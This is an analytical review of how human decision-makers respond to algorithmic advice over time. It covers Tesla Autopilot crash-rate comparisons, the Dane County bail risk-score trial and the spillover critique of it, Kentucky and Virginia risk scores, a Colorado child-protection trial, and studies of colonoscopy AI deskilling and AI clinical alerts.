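On each kind of road, the crash rate is the same whether the system is on or off. But when data from all the roads are combined, cars appear to crash 48% less often with the system on. If the system made every mile 20% more dangerous, it would still appear to reduce crashes by 37%. It would have to nearly double the risk before the comparison showed any harm.

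Comparing all miles driven in equipped cars with all miles driven in unequipped cars avoids this error. In the example, both groups would have 400 crashes per 100 million miles, so the comparison would correctly show that the system had no effect. Cicchino and HLDI therefore compare cars by their equipment, although differences between people who buy the system and people who don't can still distort the results, as can owners who rarely use it.

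### Tesla's crash rates per mile

Every quarter from June 2018 to December 2022, Tesla published the average number of miles between crashes when drivers were using Autopilot, its partial automation system, and when they were not. Goodall (2023) explains in *A Note on Tesla's Revised Safety Report Crash Rates* that the reports at first divided miles without Autopilot according to whether features such as emergency braking were active. In January 2022, Tesla revised its past figures and kept only two categories, with and without Autopilot.

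Drivers use Autopilot mostly on freeways, so Tesla's comparison of crash rates partly reflects differences in road type. In Tesla's figures, cars using Autopilot crashed 43% less often than cars using only the active safety features. In *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data*, Goodall (2023) adjusted for freeway driving, using the mix of roads from a separate study that had recorded people driving the same models. After the adjustment, the difference was 10%.

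The remaining 10% could be a real benefit, but it is too uncertain to be good evidence of one. The road mix came from a different group of drivers, and even on freeways people may use Autopilot when conditions are easier. Comparing Teslas with the average American car has further problems. Goodall calculated that adjusting for drivers' ages would raise Tesla's reported crash rates by 11%. Tesla also had not made clear how severe a crash had to be to count.

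In January 2017, the federal regulator NHTSA made a similar claim, with a better design but bad data. It announced that the rate of crashes with an airbag deployment had fallen by almost 40% in Teslas after the company installed Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that keeps the car in its lane. Because NHTSA compared crashes before and after installation and counted all miles, the choice of roads and the type of buyer should not have affected the result much.

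*NHTSA's Implausible Safety Claim* re-examined the data, obtained through a lawsuit, and found that the mileage at installation appeared to be on record for fewer than half of the cars. If miles driven before installation are missing, the earlier crash rate and the improvement both look larger than they were.

Carmakers could estimate the safety effect of these systems much better with data that many of their vehicles already send them. PARTS wants to measure how many miles people drive with each system switched on, and NHTSA's *PARTS* now lists Tesla among the participating companies. Researchers would also need to know which roads those miles were on, and even that might not be enough. Cicchino notes that drivers use partial automation less on curves, where cars are more likely to run off the road. Comparing miles with the system on and off along the same freeway could make the system look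 safer than it is, because drivers use it more on the straighter stretches.

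## When one judge decides cases with and without algorithmic advice

A judge who sees algorithmic advice in some cases may decide others differently, just as drivers may carry habits from assisted driving into miles without assistance. The clearest example is the trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge saw a risk score for about half of the people who came to court after an arrest. Other researchers have used its public data to argue that the trial could not measure what effect the score would have if the judge saw it in every case.

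### The Dane County trial

Soon after an arrest in Dane County, a judge (officially a court commissioner) decides how the defendant can go free until the case is resolved. Some defendants get a signature bond, which lets them go free without paying if they sign a promise to return to court. Others have to deposit cash bail first.

The risk score is the Public Safety Assessment, or PSA. It gives each defendant two ratings from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing a court date and one for the risk of committing a new crime, and it flags some defendants as a higher risk for violent crime. It uses age and criminal history, but not race or gender. A second formula combines these ratings with local policy to recommend a signature bond or cash bail. The judge can ignore the recommendation.

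A clerk numbered the cases in the order they arrived. For even-numbered cases only, court staff gave the judge a printout of the scores, the recommendation and the defendant's record. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) covers the first 12 months and includes only each person's first case, for a total of 1,891 cases.

| | Score shown (948 cases) | Score not shown (943 cases) |
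|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 74.4% | 74.8% |
| Cash bail, smaller amounts | 13.7% | 14.0% |
| Cash bail, over $1,000 | 11.9% | 11.2% |
| Missed a court date | 29.7% | 29.3% |
| New crime | 27.3% | 28.0% |
| New violent crime | 6.3% | 5.2% |

All of these differences are small enough to be due to chance. There were hints that the score made the judge more lenient towards women at every risk level and stricter towards high-risk men, which would widen an existing gender gap. Imai and colleagues found no clear effect on racial differences.

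A score could still help without changing these averages if it moved cash bail from people who would have behaved well anyway to people whom bail would restrain. To check for this, Imai and colleagues estimated how many defendants were of each kind. They estimated that 67% were "safe" and would attend court regardless of bail, 20% were "risky" and would miss court regardless, and the other 13% would attend if cash bail were set high enough. The score had little overall effect on the judge's decisions in any group. These estimates assume that the data include everything relevant the judge knew. That is doubtful, because defence lawyers sometimes told the judge about a defendant's job or family, but the results changed little when the researchers relaxed the assumption.

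The trial continued until the end of 2019. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) summarises the final results, which are similar for crime but clearer for decisions. Among defendants with a rating of 5 for new crime, 45% got a signature bond when the score was available and 58% when it was not. Among all defendants, 28% committed a new crime with the score available and 27% without it. Neither this difference nor those in missed court dates and days in jail were significant.

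### Whether the advice improved the judge's decisions

In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) used the same 1,891 cases to study how often the judge was right. They counted a signature bond as a mistake if the defendant then committed a crime or missed a court date, and cash bail as a mistake if the defendant would have done neither on a signature bond.

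Nobody sees how a defendant who had to post cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond, so the researchers can't count the unnecessary cash bail in either group. But they can work out how the score changed the amount. Because assignment was random, the share of people who would behave well on a signature bond is the same in both groups, apart from chance. Each of those people gets either a signature bond (correctly) or cash bail (unnecessarily). So if correct signature bonds rise by one percentage point, unnecessary cash bail must fall by one point.

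For example, in the counts that Imai and colleagues published for new crime, when the judge decided without the score, 22.4% of defendants got a signature bond and committed a new crime, and 52.4% got one and did not. With the score, the figures were 21.3% and 53.1%. Mistaken signature bonds fell by 1.1 percentage points and unnecessary cash bail by 0.7, for a total reduction in mistakes of about 1.7 points. The margin of error on this simple comparison is about 7 points in either direction.

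Ben-Michael and colleagues adjusted for defendants' characteristics, which should make the estimate more precise, and found no significant improvement for any of the outcomes. In the published version, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) call the results an illustration of their method, because they had only the interim data. (They describe these data as slightly updated, but the preprint says 18% of defendants missed a court date, compared with 29.5% in the earlier analysis.)

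The judge did pay some attention to the score. The preprint compares the judge's decisions with the score's recommendations, including the ones the judge never saw:

| Recommendation | Judge required cash bail, score not shown | Judge required cash bail, score shown |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 14.9% (89 of 599) | 11.4% (70 of 613) |
| Cash bail | 43.3% (149 of 344) | 51.6% (173 of 335) |

Cash bail became more common when the judge saw a recommendation for it and less common when the judge saw a recommendation for a signature bond. These shifts amount to about 28 more cash-bail decisions in the first group and 21 fewer in the second, so they nearly cancel in the overall average. Agreement with the recommendation rose from 69.9% to 75.5%, an increase that is unlikely to be due to chance.

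The score therefore seems to have changed the judge's decision in only about one case in eighteen. Even if every change had corrected a mistake, the error rate would have fallen by 5.6 percentage points, which is within the margin of error of the simple comparison. The null result is better evidence that the judge didn't use the advice much than it is about whether the judge used it well, for which it is weak evidence.

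### The test for spillover between cases

Both analyses assume that the judge's decision in one case doesn't depend on whether earlier cases had the score. Imai and colleagues thought this reasonable because they included only first arrests. That keeps any defendant from appearing twice, but the judge could still learn from earlier cases. The judge presumably also saw scores in the repeat cases that the researchers left out.

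They also tested the assumption. The judge decided the 1,891 cases on 274 dates. Because the researchers didn't know the order of cases within a date, they checked whether the share of cases with the score on one date predicted how harsh the judge was on the next. To find out how strong a relationship chance would produce, they kept the real assignments on every second date, redrew the others at random many times, and repeated the analysis. In 71% of the redraws, the relationship was at least as strong as the real one, so they found no evidence of spillover.

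They warned that the test could detect only large effects. It had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if having the score in every case on one date, rather than in none, multiplied the odds of a harsher decision on the next date by about 2.7. That would raise a defendant's 25% chance of cash bail to about 48%.

Ben-Michael and colleagues cite this test in support of the same assumption.

### How responsiveness could depend on earlier cases

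Raji and Liu think the assumption is wrong. In their model, the judge has a default decision for every case, which is the one the judge would make without the score. If the score's recommendation matches the default, the decision stays the same. If it conflicts, the judge follows the recommendation with probability J, called the judge's responsiveness, and otherwise sticks to the default.

Earlier researchers mostly treated responsiveness as a fixed trait of each judge. Raji and Liu let it depend on what the judge has seen so far, and they give three versions. In the simplest form of each, b is the judge's baseline responsiveness and a measures how sensitive it is to experience:

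- Exposure: J = b + a × (share of earlier cases in which the judge saw the score)
- Limited capacity: J = b − a × (share of earlier cases in which the judge saw a high-risk prediction)
- Loss of trust: J = b − a × (share of earlier cases in which the judge saw a prediction that proved wrong)

The exposure version reflects evidence that people like to decide consistently. A judge who gets the score only occasionally may stick to a routine that works without it, while a judge who always gets it may make it part of the routine.

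In the capacity version, a judge who sees too many high-risk predictions stops acting on them. Raji and Liu acknowledge that the evidence for this is mixed, because some studies find that people under pressure rely more on algorithms.

The trust version fits hospitals better than bail hearings. A clinician who gets an alert for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, often finds out soon whether the patient had it. A judge may not learn for months whether a released defendant committed a new crime, and never learns what a detained defendant would have done if released.

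All three versions violate SUTVA, the assumption that a case's result depends only on its own treatment. The proof compares two histories for the same judge, who sees a score for the current case in both. In the first history the judge saw no scores in earlier cases, and in the second the judge saw one in every earlier case. Under the exposure version, J is higher after the second history. Under the capacity version, it is lower if any earlier prediction was high-risk, and under the trust version, it is lower if any earlier prediction was wrong. If the recommendation might conflict with the judge's default, the same defendant can get a different decision depending on the judge's earlier cases.

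The violation affects the judge's decisions but not how defendants respond to them. In the model, a defendant released on a signature bond behaves the same way whatever scores the judge saw in other cases.

It also affects only the cases with the score, since the judge always makes the default decision in the others. The cases without the score are therefore an uncontaminated control group. A judge who learned to guess the missing scores would contaminate it, but Raji and Liu leave this possibility out of the formulas.

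### How much the estimate changes

Suppose the outcome is whether the judge requires cash bail. Let ρ be the average gap between the recommendation and the judge's default. If the score recommends cash bail in 45% of cases and the judge alone would require it in 25%, ρ is 0.2. The gap closes only when the judge follows the advice, so showing the score raises the cash bail rate by J × ρ.

Raji and Liu compare two ways to run a trial with two identical judges who each hear half the cases. With case-level randomisation, each judge sees the score in a random half of their cases. With judge-level randomisation, one judge sees it in every case and the other never does. The judges see scores for the same number of defendants under both designs.

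Suppose that b = 0.3, a = 0.4 and ρ = 0.2 in the exposure version. Under case-level randomisation, each judge has seen the score in about half of earlier cases, so J = 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.5 and the estimated effect is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. Under judge-level randomisation, a judge assigned to see the score has seen it in every earlier case, so J = 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7 and the estimate is 0.14. The difference is aρ/2, or 0.04. The case-level trial would therefore underestimate the effect of showing the score in every case by more than a quarter.

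The capacity version reverses the bias. Let b = 0.5, with a and ρ as before, and suppose that half of all predictions are high-risk (γ = 0.5). Under case-level randomisation, the judge has seen a high-risk prediction in a quarter of earlier cases, so J = 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.4 and the estimate is 0.08. When the judge sees every score, that share rises to a half, J falls to 0.3, and the estimate is 0.06. The difference is now −aργ/2, or −0.02, so the case-level trial overstates the influence the score would have in full use.

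The trust version works the same way, with the error rate θ in place of γ. Raji and Liu put the accuracy of the PSA's recommendations at about 54%, so θ would be about 0.46.

| Version | J, score in half of cases | J, score in every case | Case-level estimate | Judge-level estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure (b = 0.3) | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.100 | 0.140 |
| Limited capacity (b = 0.5, γ = 0.5) | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.080 | 0.060 |
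| Loss of trust (b = 0.5, θ = 0.46) | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.082 | 0.063 |

The arithmetic is correct in both designs. The case-level trial estimates the direct effect at a deployment level of one half, and the judge-level trial estimates the effect of going from no use to full use. The two estimates differ because responsiveness depends on the deployment level.

If the judge also learned to guess the score, the case-level estimate would fall further. In the exposure example, suppose the judge acts on a correct guess in 10% of the untreated cases where the advice would conflict with the default. Cash bail then rises by 0.02 in the untreated group, and the estimate drops from 0.10 to 0.08. Under judge-level randomisation the untreated judge has no scores to learn from, so the estimate stays at 0.14.

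A real judge could respond to exposure, workload and mistakes at once. If the judge were equally sensitive to exposure and to high-risk predictions, exposure would have the larger effect, because only some predictions are high-risk. But nobody has measured these sensitivities, so even the direction of the bias in Dane County is unknown.

### Why the test would probably miss this

In the formulas, responsiveness depends on the judge's whole history. Over a long trial that assigns the score by something like a coin flip, the share of cases with the score settles close to one half. After 1,000 cases, it typically differs from one half by about 1.6 percentage points. With a = 0.4, a difference of that size changes J by less than 0.01. The judge may be much less responsive than one who always sees the score, but that responsiveness stays about the same throughout the trial.

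Reshuffling the order of the cases doesn't help, because the overall share with the score stays the same. Imai and colleagues' test redraws some assignments instead of reordering them, but each redraw still provides the score in about half of the cases. As Raji and Liu point out, such a test can detect only effects that depend on the order of cases. It can't compare a judge who sees the score half the time with one who always sees it, because no judge in the trial always sees it. Exposure varies somewhat over the first few dozen cases, but far too little to be useful.

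The test would have a second weakness even if the judge remembered only the previous date, because it measures how harsh the decisions were rather than how often they matched the advice. A more responsive judge requires cash bail more often when the score recommends it and less often when it doesn't, and these changes largely cancel out. In the trial, the score recommended cash bail in 36.5% of the cases where the judge didn't see it, and the judge required it in 25.2% of them, so ρ was about 0.11. If a date full of scores raised J from 0.3 to 0.7 on the next date, cash bail would rise by about 4 points in the cases with the score and 2 points across all cases. The test had a good chance of detecting only rises of more than 20 points.

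Raji and Liu looked at agreement directly and found that, among cases with the score, the judge's daily rate of agreement was higher on dates when more cases had it (a correlation of 0.26). Among cases without the score, the correlation was −0.18. They consider this far from conclusive, and part of it could come from how they calculated the daily rates. For example, if they counted agreement in either group as zero on dates when that group had no cases, that alone would produce correlations in these directions. Their daily averages of 70.1% with the score and 65.9% without are consistent with that explanation, since both are several points below the rates across all cases.

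They also report a correlation of 0.24 between exposure and agreement on the next date, which is harder to explain in this way. Chance would very rarely produce a correlation that large over 274 dates. But it would suggest that the judge has a short memory, rather than responding to the average of all past cases as in the formulas. If so, exposure varied a lot during the trial, and a better test on the same data might measure its effect.

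### Simulations with the Dane County data

Raji and Liu also ran simulations to see how the trial's results might have changed under other designs. They divided the real cases among two or three imaginary judges and used the formulas to generate new decisions. They assumed the formulas rather than estimating them from judges' behaviour, and they describe the exercise as an illustration of their model.

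To vary the judges' exposure to the score, the study compared splitting the scored cases evenly between two judges with giving them all to one. It also tried giving three judges 60%, 30% and 10% of the scored cases. The judge with 60% saw the score in about 90% of their own cases. The estimated effect on decisions changed most when one of two judges got every scored case. It changed by up to a factor of ten for non-white women but hardly at all for white men.

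The tenfold change is less serious than it sounds, because only 154 of the 1,891 defendants were non-white women, and the score was available for 73 of them. A ratio can also be large simply because the original effect was small.

The capacity simulation changed the rating at which someone is classified as high-risk. The paper's main text reports that lowering this threshold, which produces more high-risk predictions, reduced the measured effect on decisions, but the appendix reports that it increased the effect. Either is possible in principle, because more high-risk predictions make the judge less responsive but also widen the gap between the advice and the judge's default, which gives a responsive judge more to change.

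To study trust, Raji and Liu corrected some of the score's wrong predictions. They found that a more accurate score had a larger effect on decisions, as the formula implies.

Nobody knows what the judge would have decided alone in the cases with the score, so Raji and Liu's simulations all use the judge's actual decisions as the defaults, although these already include any response to the advice. The capacity and trust simulations also assume a baseline responsiveness of 0.6, but the judge in the trial seems to have been much less responsive. The judge disagreed with the recommendation in 30.1% of cases when it was hidden and 24.5% when it was visible. This means the judge followed about 19% of the recommendations that conflicted with the judge's default decision, with a margin of error from roughly 7% to 31%.

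In the simulations, the correctness of decisions typically changed about a tenth as much as the decisions themselves. So even if responsiveness works as Raji and Liu suppose, the finding that the score did little to improve decisions may be fairly reliable.

### How much the criticism damages the trial

The trial remains good evidence about partial use. It shows what happened when this judge saw the score in half of all cases, including any effect of that exposure on the judge. That could be useful to a court that can produce the score for only some defendants, perhaps because criminal records often arrive late. It is less useful to a county deciding whether to show the score at every hearing.

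For that decision, the exposure version at least limits how wrong the trial could be. Responsiveness is b + a/2 when the judge sees half the scores and b + a when the judge sees them all. Since b can't be negative, responsiveness in full use can be at most twice what it was in the trial. Agreement rose by 5.6 points in the trial, so on this formula it would rise by at most about 11 points in full use, before allowing for chance.

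This limit depends on the judge's responsiveness growing linearly with the share of cases that have a score. Raji and Liu also describe a judge who ignores the score until that share passes some threshold, and then always follows it. Full use could then have a far larger effect than one would infer from the trial. But the real judge followed about a fifth of the conflicting advice, whereas a judge with such a threshold would have followed all or none of it for most of the trial, unless the threshold was very close to one half.

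The possible bias is also smaller than the uncertainty from chance. With ρ at its real value of 0.11 and a = 0.4, as in the example, the trial would understate the effect on cash bail by about 2 percentage points. The margin of error in the first year's data is about ±4 points.

Whether the judge follows the algorithm's advice may hardly matter for public safety. Danser and colleagues estimate that only about 5% of defendants would misbehave on a signature bond but not if they had to post bail. If the judge had followed every recommendation, cash bail would have replaced a signature bond for 20.7% of defendants, and a signature bond would have replaced cash bail for 9.4%. If bail makes the difference for 5% of each group, new crime would fall by about 0.6 percentage points, from a rate of about 28%. With the 13% that Imai and colleagues estimated for missed court dates, the fall would be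 about 1.5 points. A score good at identifying the people whom bail would restrain could do better, but Danser and colleagues found that defendants with high ratings missed court only slightly more often than those with low ones.

Following the PSA's recommendations more often might make the judge's decisions worse. Ben-Michael and colleagues estimate that if the court had always carried out those recommendations, they would have led to more unnecessary cash bail than the judge's own decisions did. If seeing the score every time made the judge follow it more often, a trial of full use would find a larger effect on decisions, but not necessarily a benefit.

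The trial's more serious limitation is how few decision-makers it followed. Raji and Liu treat it as a trial of one judge, although the final report refers to "Commissioners", so others may have heard some cases later. Prosecutors and defence lawyers also saw the score and could have adapted their arguments to it. Another judge might trust the score far more, or not read it at all. Giving one judge the score in every case and another judge none would avoid mixed exposure, but with only two judges, nobody could separate the effect of the score from the differences between them.

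## How judges, caseworkers and clinicians adapt over months

People who work with an AI system for months may start to ignore its advice, come to depend on it, or learn from it. If judges start to ignore a risk score, their decisions with it become more like their decisions without it, so early results overstate its later effect. If doctors come to depend on an AI and pay less attention without it, their unassisted work gets worse, and the AI looks more useful by comparison than it is. Learning from the AI has the opposite effect because it improves their unassisted work.

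The Dane County trial couldn't show which of these was happening, because the judge saw the score in about half of the cases throughout. More evidence comes from other courts, child protection and clinics, although few of the studies were designed to measure adaptation.

### Kentucky's bail recommendations

Kentucky has scored defendants' risk before trial since 1976, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis. In June 2011, the state made the scores mandatory and began recommending that judges set no money bail for lower-risk defendants.

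Judges responded quickly at first. The Intercept (2020) describes a 2018 study in which the law professor Megan Stevenson found that the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the following months. By the beginning of 2016, more than half of that increase had disappeared, which Stevenson attributed to judges returning to their old habits.

The effect on how many people got out of jail was smaller from the start, presumably because many of the defendants who no longer had to pay bail would have found the money anyway. In a policy brief, Stevenson and Doleac (2018) estimated that the release rate rose by 4 percentage points, compared with 37 if judges had always followed the tool.

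Once the scores were mandatory, Kentucky had no unassisted cases to use as a control group, so an evaluator has to compare decisions with those from before June 2011. The result depends heavily on the period studied. An evaluator who stopped after a few months would have predicted a lasting rise of 13 points, at least twice what remained by 2016. If the effect shrank steadily from 13 points to 6, pooling all the years would give about 9.5 points, which is too low for the first year and too high for the last.

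In a court where judges see advice in only some cases, this kind of fading would be easy to confuse with learning. The gap between advised and unadvised cases shrinks if judges go back to their old decisions, which means the advice has stopped working. It also shrinks if judges learn to make the recommended decision without being told, which means the advice now affects every decision. Researchers can distinguish the two using data from before the change. In Kentucky, fewer people were released without money bail by 2016 than just after the change, so judges had not simply absorbed the recommendation.

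The economist Albright could separate the effect of Kentucky's recommendation from the effect of the score because judges already had the scores, and the new recommendation applied only to defendants below a cut-off. Albright compared how decisions changed in June 2011 for defendants above and below the cut-off, and found that the recommendation increased decisions without money bail by 50%. The proposed reason is that a mistake has milder consequences for a judge if the official recommendation was lenient.

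Albright also found that judges overrode the lenient recommendation more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same risk score.

Albright's method uses higher-risk defendants as a control group, but the same judges decided their cases. If judges took the absence of a lenient recommendation as a warning and became stricter with these defendants, the 50% estimate is too high. If judges got used to releasing people without money bail and did it more often for everyone, the estimate is too low.

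### Virginia's sentencing scores

Virginia gives judges a score for the risk that someone convicted of a felony will offend again. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) found that judges gave longer sentences to people with higher scores and shorter sentences to people with lower ones. But it found no robust evidence that reoffending fell as a result, and judges appeared to use the scores less over time.

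Judges also overrode the score in a consistent way. Young people tend to get high scores because they are more likely to reoffend, but judges often treated them leniently anyway. Stevenson and Doleac connect this with a long tradition of seeing young offenders as less to blame. The published version of the paper, Stevenson and Doleac (2024), reports no detectable gain in public safety or fall in incarceration.

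This leniency towards the young limits what the score can do in practice, so an evaluator who wants to know the effect of giving scores to real judges should count it as part of that effect. It doesn't bias a comparison of sentences with and without the score. The flat reoffending rate doesn't show that the score predicts badly, because judges had set aside one of its most important inputs.

Because use of the scores declined, an average over the whole period overstates how much they still influence sentences at the end of it. This bias is in the same direction as in Kentucky. Stevenson and Doleac didn't find a safety benefit, so the average can hardly overstate one.

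### Caseworkers who handled families with and without a score

Child protection workers often have only minutes to decide whether a report of abuse or neglect needs an investigation. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) describes a randomised trial of a risk score for these decisions in a large Colorado county. The trial lasted 17 months from November 2020 and covered 4,681 children.

Teams of about five workers met each weekday morning to review the new reports. For a random set of households, they could look up a score from 1 to 20 for each child. The score estimated the chance that the agency would place the child in foster care within two years, based mostly on the family's past contact with the agency. Workers could find nearly all of the information used to calculate the score themselves, and they could ignore the score.

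Grimon and Mills assigned each household to a group, with or without a score, the first time it came up. The household stayed in that group if someone reported it again, so families with several reports couldn't move between groups. But the same workers handled both groups. About 170 people took part in the meetings during the trial, and a team could discuss a family with a score and then one without.

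Children in the group with scores later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, or about 0.13 per child instead of 0.17. The evidence for this is moderately strong. If the score had no effect, chance would produce a difference this large about 7% of the time. A combined index of six kinds of hospital visit linked to maltreatment also improved, by an amount that chance alone would produce just under 5% of the time. In an earlier version of the paper, Grimon and Mills estimated the reduction in injury admissions at 29%.

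Workers consulted the score in at least 73% of the cases where they could, but they were hardly more likely to investigate high-scoring children than low-scoring ones. They investigated about 30% of reports with or without the tool. Grimon and Mills think the score saved workers the effort of piecing together a family's history and left them more attention for the new allegation. The notes from the meetings fit this explanation.

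Supervisors in a second trial seem to have followed the score more directly. In *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo randomised access to the score across 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County. Access increased foster care placements and services for the children with the highest predicted risk, with little change for the others, and later reports of maltreatment fell. A score can apparently help whether staff act on it directly or it prompts them to think about something else.

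If the Colorado workers learned from the score what to look for, they would have made better decisions about the control families too, and the true benefit would be larger than 21%. In one of two tests for this kind of contamination, Grimon and Mills checked whether control children did worse on days when more of the other families had scores, which could happen if those families used up the available investigators. They found no significant sign of this, though the margins of error were large. But this test can't detect gradual learning, because a worker who has used the score for six months has the same experience on a day with few scored families as on a day with many.

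They also divided the children into four groups by the date of their first report. The benefit was about the same in the first three groups and absent in the last, probably because the hospital data ended too soon after those reports. A stable benefit would be expected if workers weren't learning, but also if they learned most of what they could in the first few weeks.

Grimon and Mills conclude that any unnoticed learning would make their estimate a conservative lower bound. That is right if workers adapted by learning, but they could also have got worse at judging families without a score. Workers used to a one-number summary may search the old records less carefully when it is missing. In interviews, workers showed no sign of consciously changing how they handled control families, and supervisors still understood what the score left out. This is somewhat reassuring, but people don't always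 notice changes in their own habits.

The estimated 21% reduction in injuries is fairly sensitive to adaptation in the control group. The true reduction would be about 29% if adaptation had lowered injuries in that group by 10%, and about 13% if it had raised them by 10%.

### Unassisted colonoscopies in Poland

The best-known evidence that professionals get worse at working without AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that in late 2021 introduced an AI that marks possible growths on the screen as the doctor looks. The centres were in a trial that switched the AI on or off depending on the date, so the doctors alternated between working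 with and without it.

Budzyń and colleagues compared unassisted colonoscopies from roughly the three months before the AI was introduced with those from roughly the three months after. They left out the first 100 procedures at each centre after the introduction, to give doctors time to get used to the AI. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

| | Before the AI | After, without the AI | After, with the AI |
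|---|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopies | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| Doctor found at least one adenoma | 28.4% | 22.4% | 25.3% |

Detection in unassisted colonoscopies fell by 6.0 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5.

Detection with the AI was 3.1 percentage points lower than the same doctors had achieved before they had it. An evaluator with data only from after the AI's arrival would miss this decline and conclude that the AI raised detection by 2.9 points. In the terms of the first section, and counting extra detection as positive, the direct effect was 2.9, the spillover effect was −6.0 and the total effect was −3.1. Across all the later colonoscopies, with and without the AI, doctors found adenomas in about 24% of patients, compared with 28.4% before.

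Only the 6-point fall is statistically significant. The 2.9-point gain has a margin of error of about 4.5 points, and the 3.1-point loss could also be due to chance.

The same problem could affect the trials used to support AI in colonoscopy. A pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials found that AI raises detection by 8.1 percentage points. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that part of this gain could come from doctors who had become worse at the unassisted procedures used as the control. If this had lowered detection by 6 points in every control group, the real gain would be only about 2 points.

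That is probably too pessimistic, because doctors who were new to AI when a trial began would have had little time to become dependent on it. Researchers could check the old data to see whether unassisted detection fell over the course of each trial, as it should have if the control groups were getting worse.

### Whether skill was what changed

The Polish study was observational, and the AI's arrival wasn't the only thing that changed. Poland suspended its national screening programme on January 1, 2022, which freed the centres to see more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Doctors may have worked faster, but Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long they spent looking. (The total workload may have grown less than these numbers suggest, because the study counted only diagnostic procedures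 and the screening ones had stopped.)

The patients also changed after the AI arrived. A larger share were men, who have more adenomas, but the patients were also slightly younger, and younger people have fewer. Adjusting for age and sex made almost no difference to the result, but it could not account for differences nobody recorded. Patients from the waiting list may have had less serious symptoms, and the reason for the colonoscopy was unknown for 37% of patients.

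The assisted procedures are another reason to doubt the 2.9-point gain. An earlier randomised trial of the same AI found that it raised detection by about 20% in relative terms. Starting from 28.4%, that would give about 34%, but the Polish doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of assisted procedures. Something seems to have reduced detection by about a quarter with the AI on and by about a fifth with it off. Less attentive doctors could explain both drops, since the AI can mark only what the doctor brings into view. Hurried doctors or healthier patients could also explain them, and in that case the unassisted group would be a fair control and the 2.9-point gain a fair estimate.

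The fall was largest at the two centres that had started with the highest detection rates, as one would expect if those rates had been high partly by luck. The five female doctors' detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the fourteen men's fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change small enough to be due to chance.

It is also unclear how much harm the missed adenomas would do, because the measured fall was in less dangerous growths. The doctors found about as many advanced adenomas, the kind most likely to become cancer, per procedure as before (0.063 compared with 0.062). Without the AI, they found eight cancers in the later period and six in the earlier one. A study this small could easily miss a real change in either advanced adenomas or cancers.

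### Colonoscopy studies since then

A Norwegian trial by Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no loss of skill. It followed 13 doctors before they had an AI, while they used it, and after they stopped, covering about 5,000 colonoscopies in total. It measured skill as the share of patients in whom the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

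| | Before the AI | With the AI | After the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI clearly helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. They seemed to keep some of the gain afterwards, but their later patients were older and fewer had inflammatory bowel disease. After adjustment for such differences, neither group did significantly better or worse than before.

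Pedersen and colleagues tested doctors who no longer had the AI, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. They suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary. If they are right, doctors don't permanently lose the skill, but a trial that alternates assisted and unassisted days would still have a contaminated control group, because doctors who concentrate less on the days without AI make the AI look better.

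The Norwegian result also does not rule out a real loss. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in Poland. These doctors found no more polyps with the AI than without it, so they may not have relied on it enough to lose any skill.

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura and colleagues, 2025) covers three years at one Japanese centre that had the AI in half of its rooms. In the rooms without it, doctors who had started with high detection rates kept improving, while the others stayed about the same. If the better doctors learned from the AI, the difference in detection rates between rooms with and without it understates its benefit. But three years of practice could have improved them anyway.

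*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter to the journal, points out that in the Japanese data, doctors found invasive cancer more than twice as often in the rooms without the AI, and found more of the larger adenomas there too. The letter suggests that the AI may distract doctors with trivial growths. That is possible for adenomas, but invasive cancers are usually hard to miss, so the difference in detection rates may well mean that the patients were less similar than they looked.

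Together, these studies make lasting skill loss seem less likely than the Polish result did, but a short-term lapse in attention is still quite plausible. A 2026 review, *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, also finds the evidence inconsistent. It adds that no randomised trial has yet shown that AI-assisted colonoscopy prevents cancers or deaths.

### Nairobi clinicians who learned from the alerts

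Clinicians at Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, seem to have adapted in a more helpful way. Penda built a tool called AI Consult that runs a language model in the background while a clinician fills in a patient's record. It shows green if it finds no problem, yellow for a moderate concern and red for a serious one. The clinician must acknowledge a red alert before continuing but doesn't have to act on it.

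*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) evaluated AI Consult between January and April 2025. OpenAI, which makes the tool's underlying model, funded the study and took part in the analysis. Penda gave the tool to a random half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. Independent physicians, who didn't know which clinicians had it, then rated the records of 5,666 visits. Clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

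The evidence of learning comes from the first alert in each category, before the clinician could correct anything. The share of visits in the AI group that produced an initial red alert fell from 45% at the start of the study to 35% by the end. Korom and colleagues interpret this as clinicians learning to avoid the mistakes that the tool flags.

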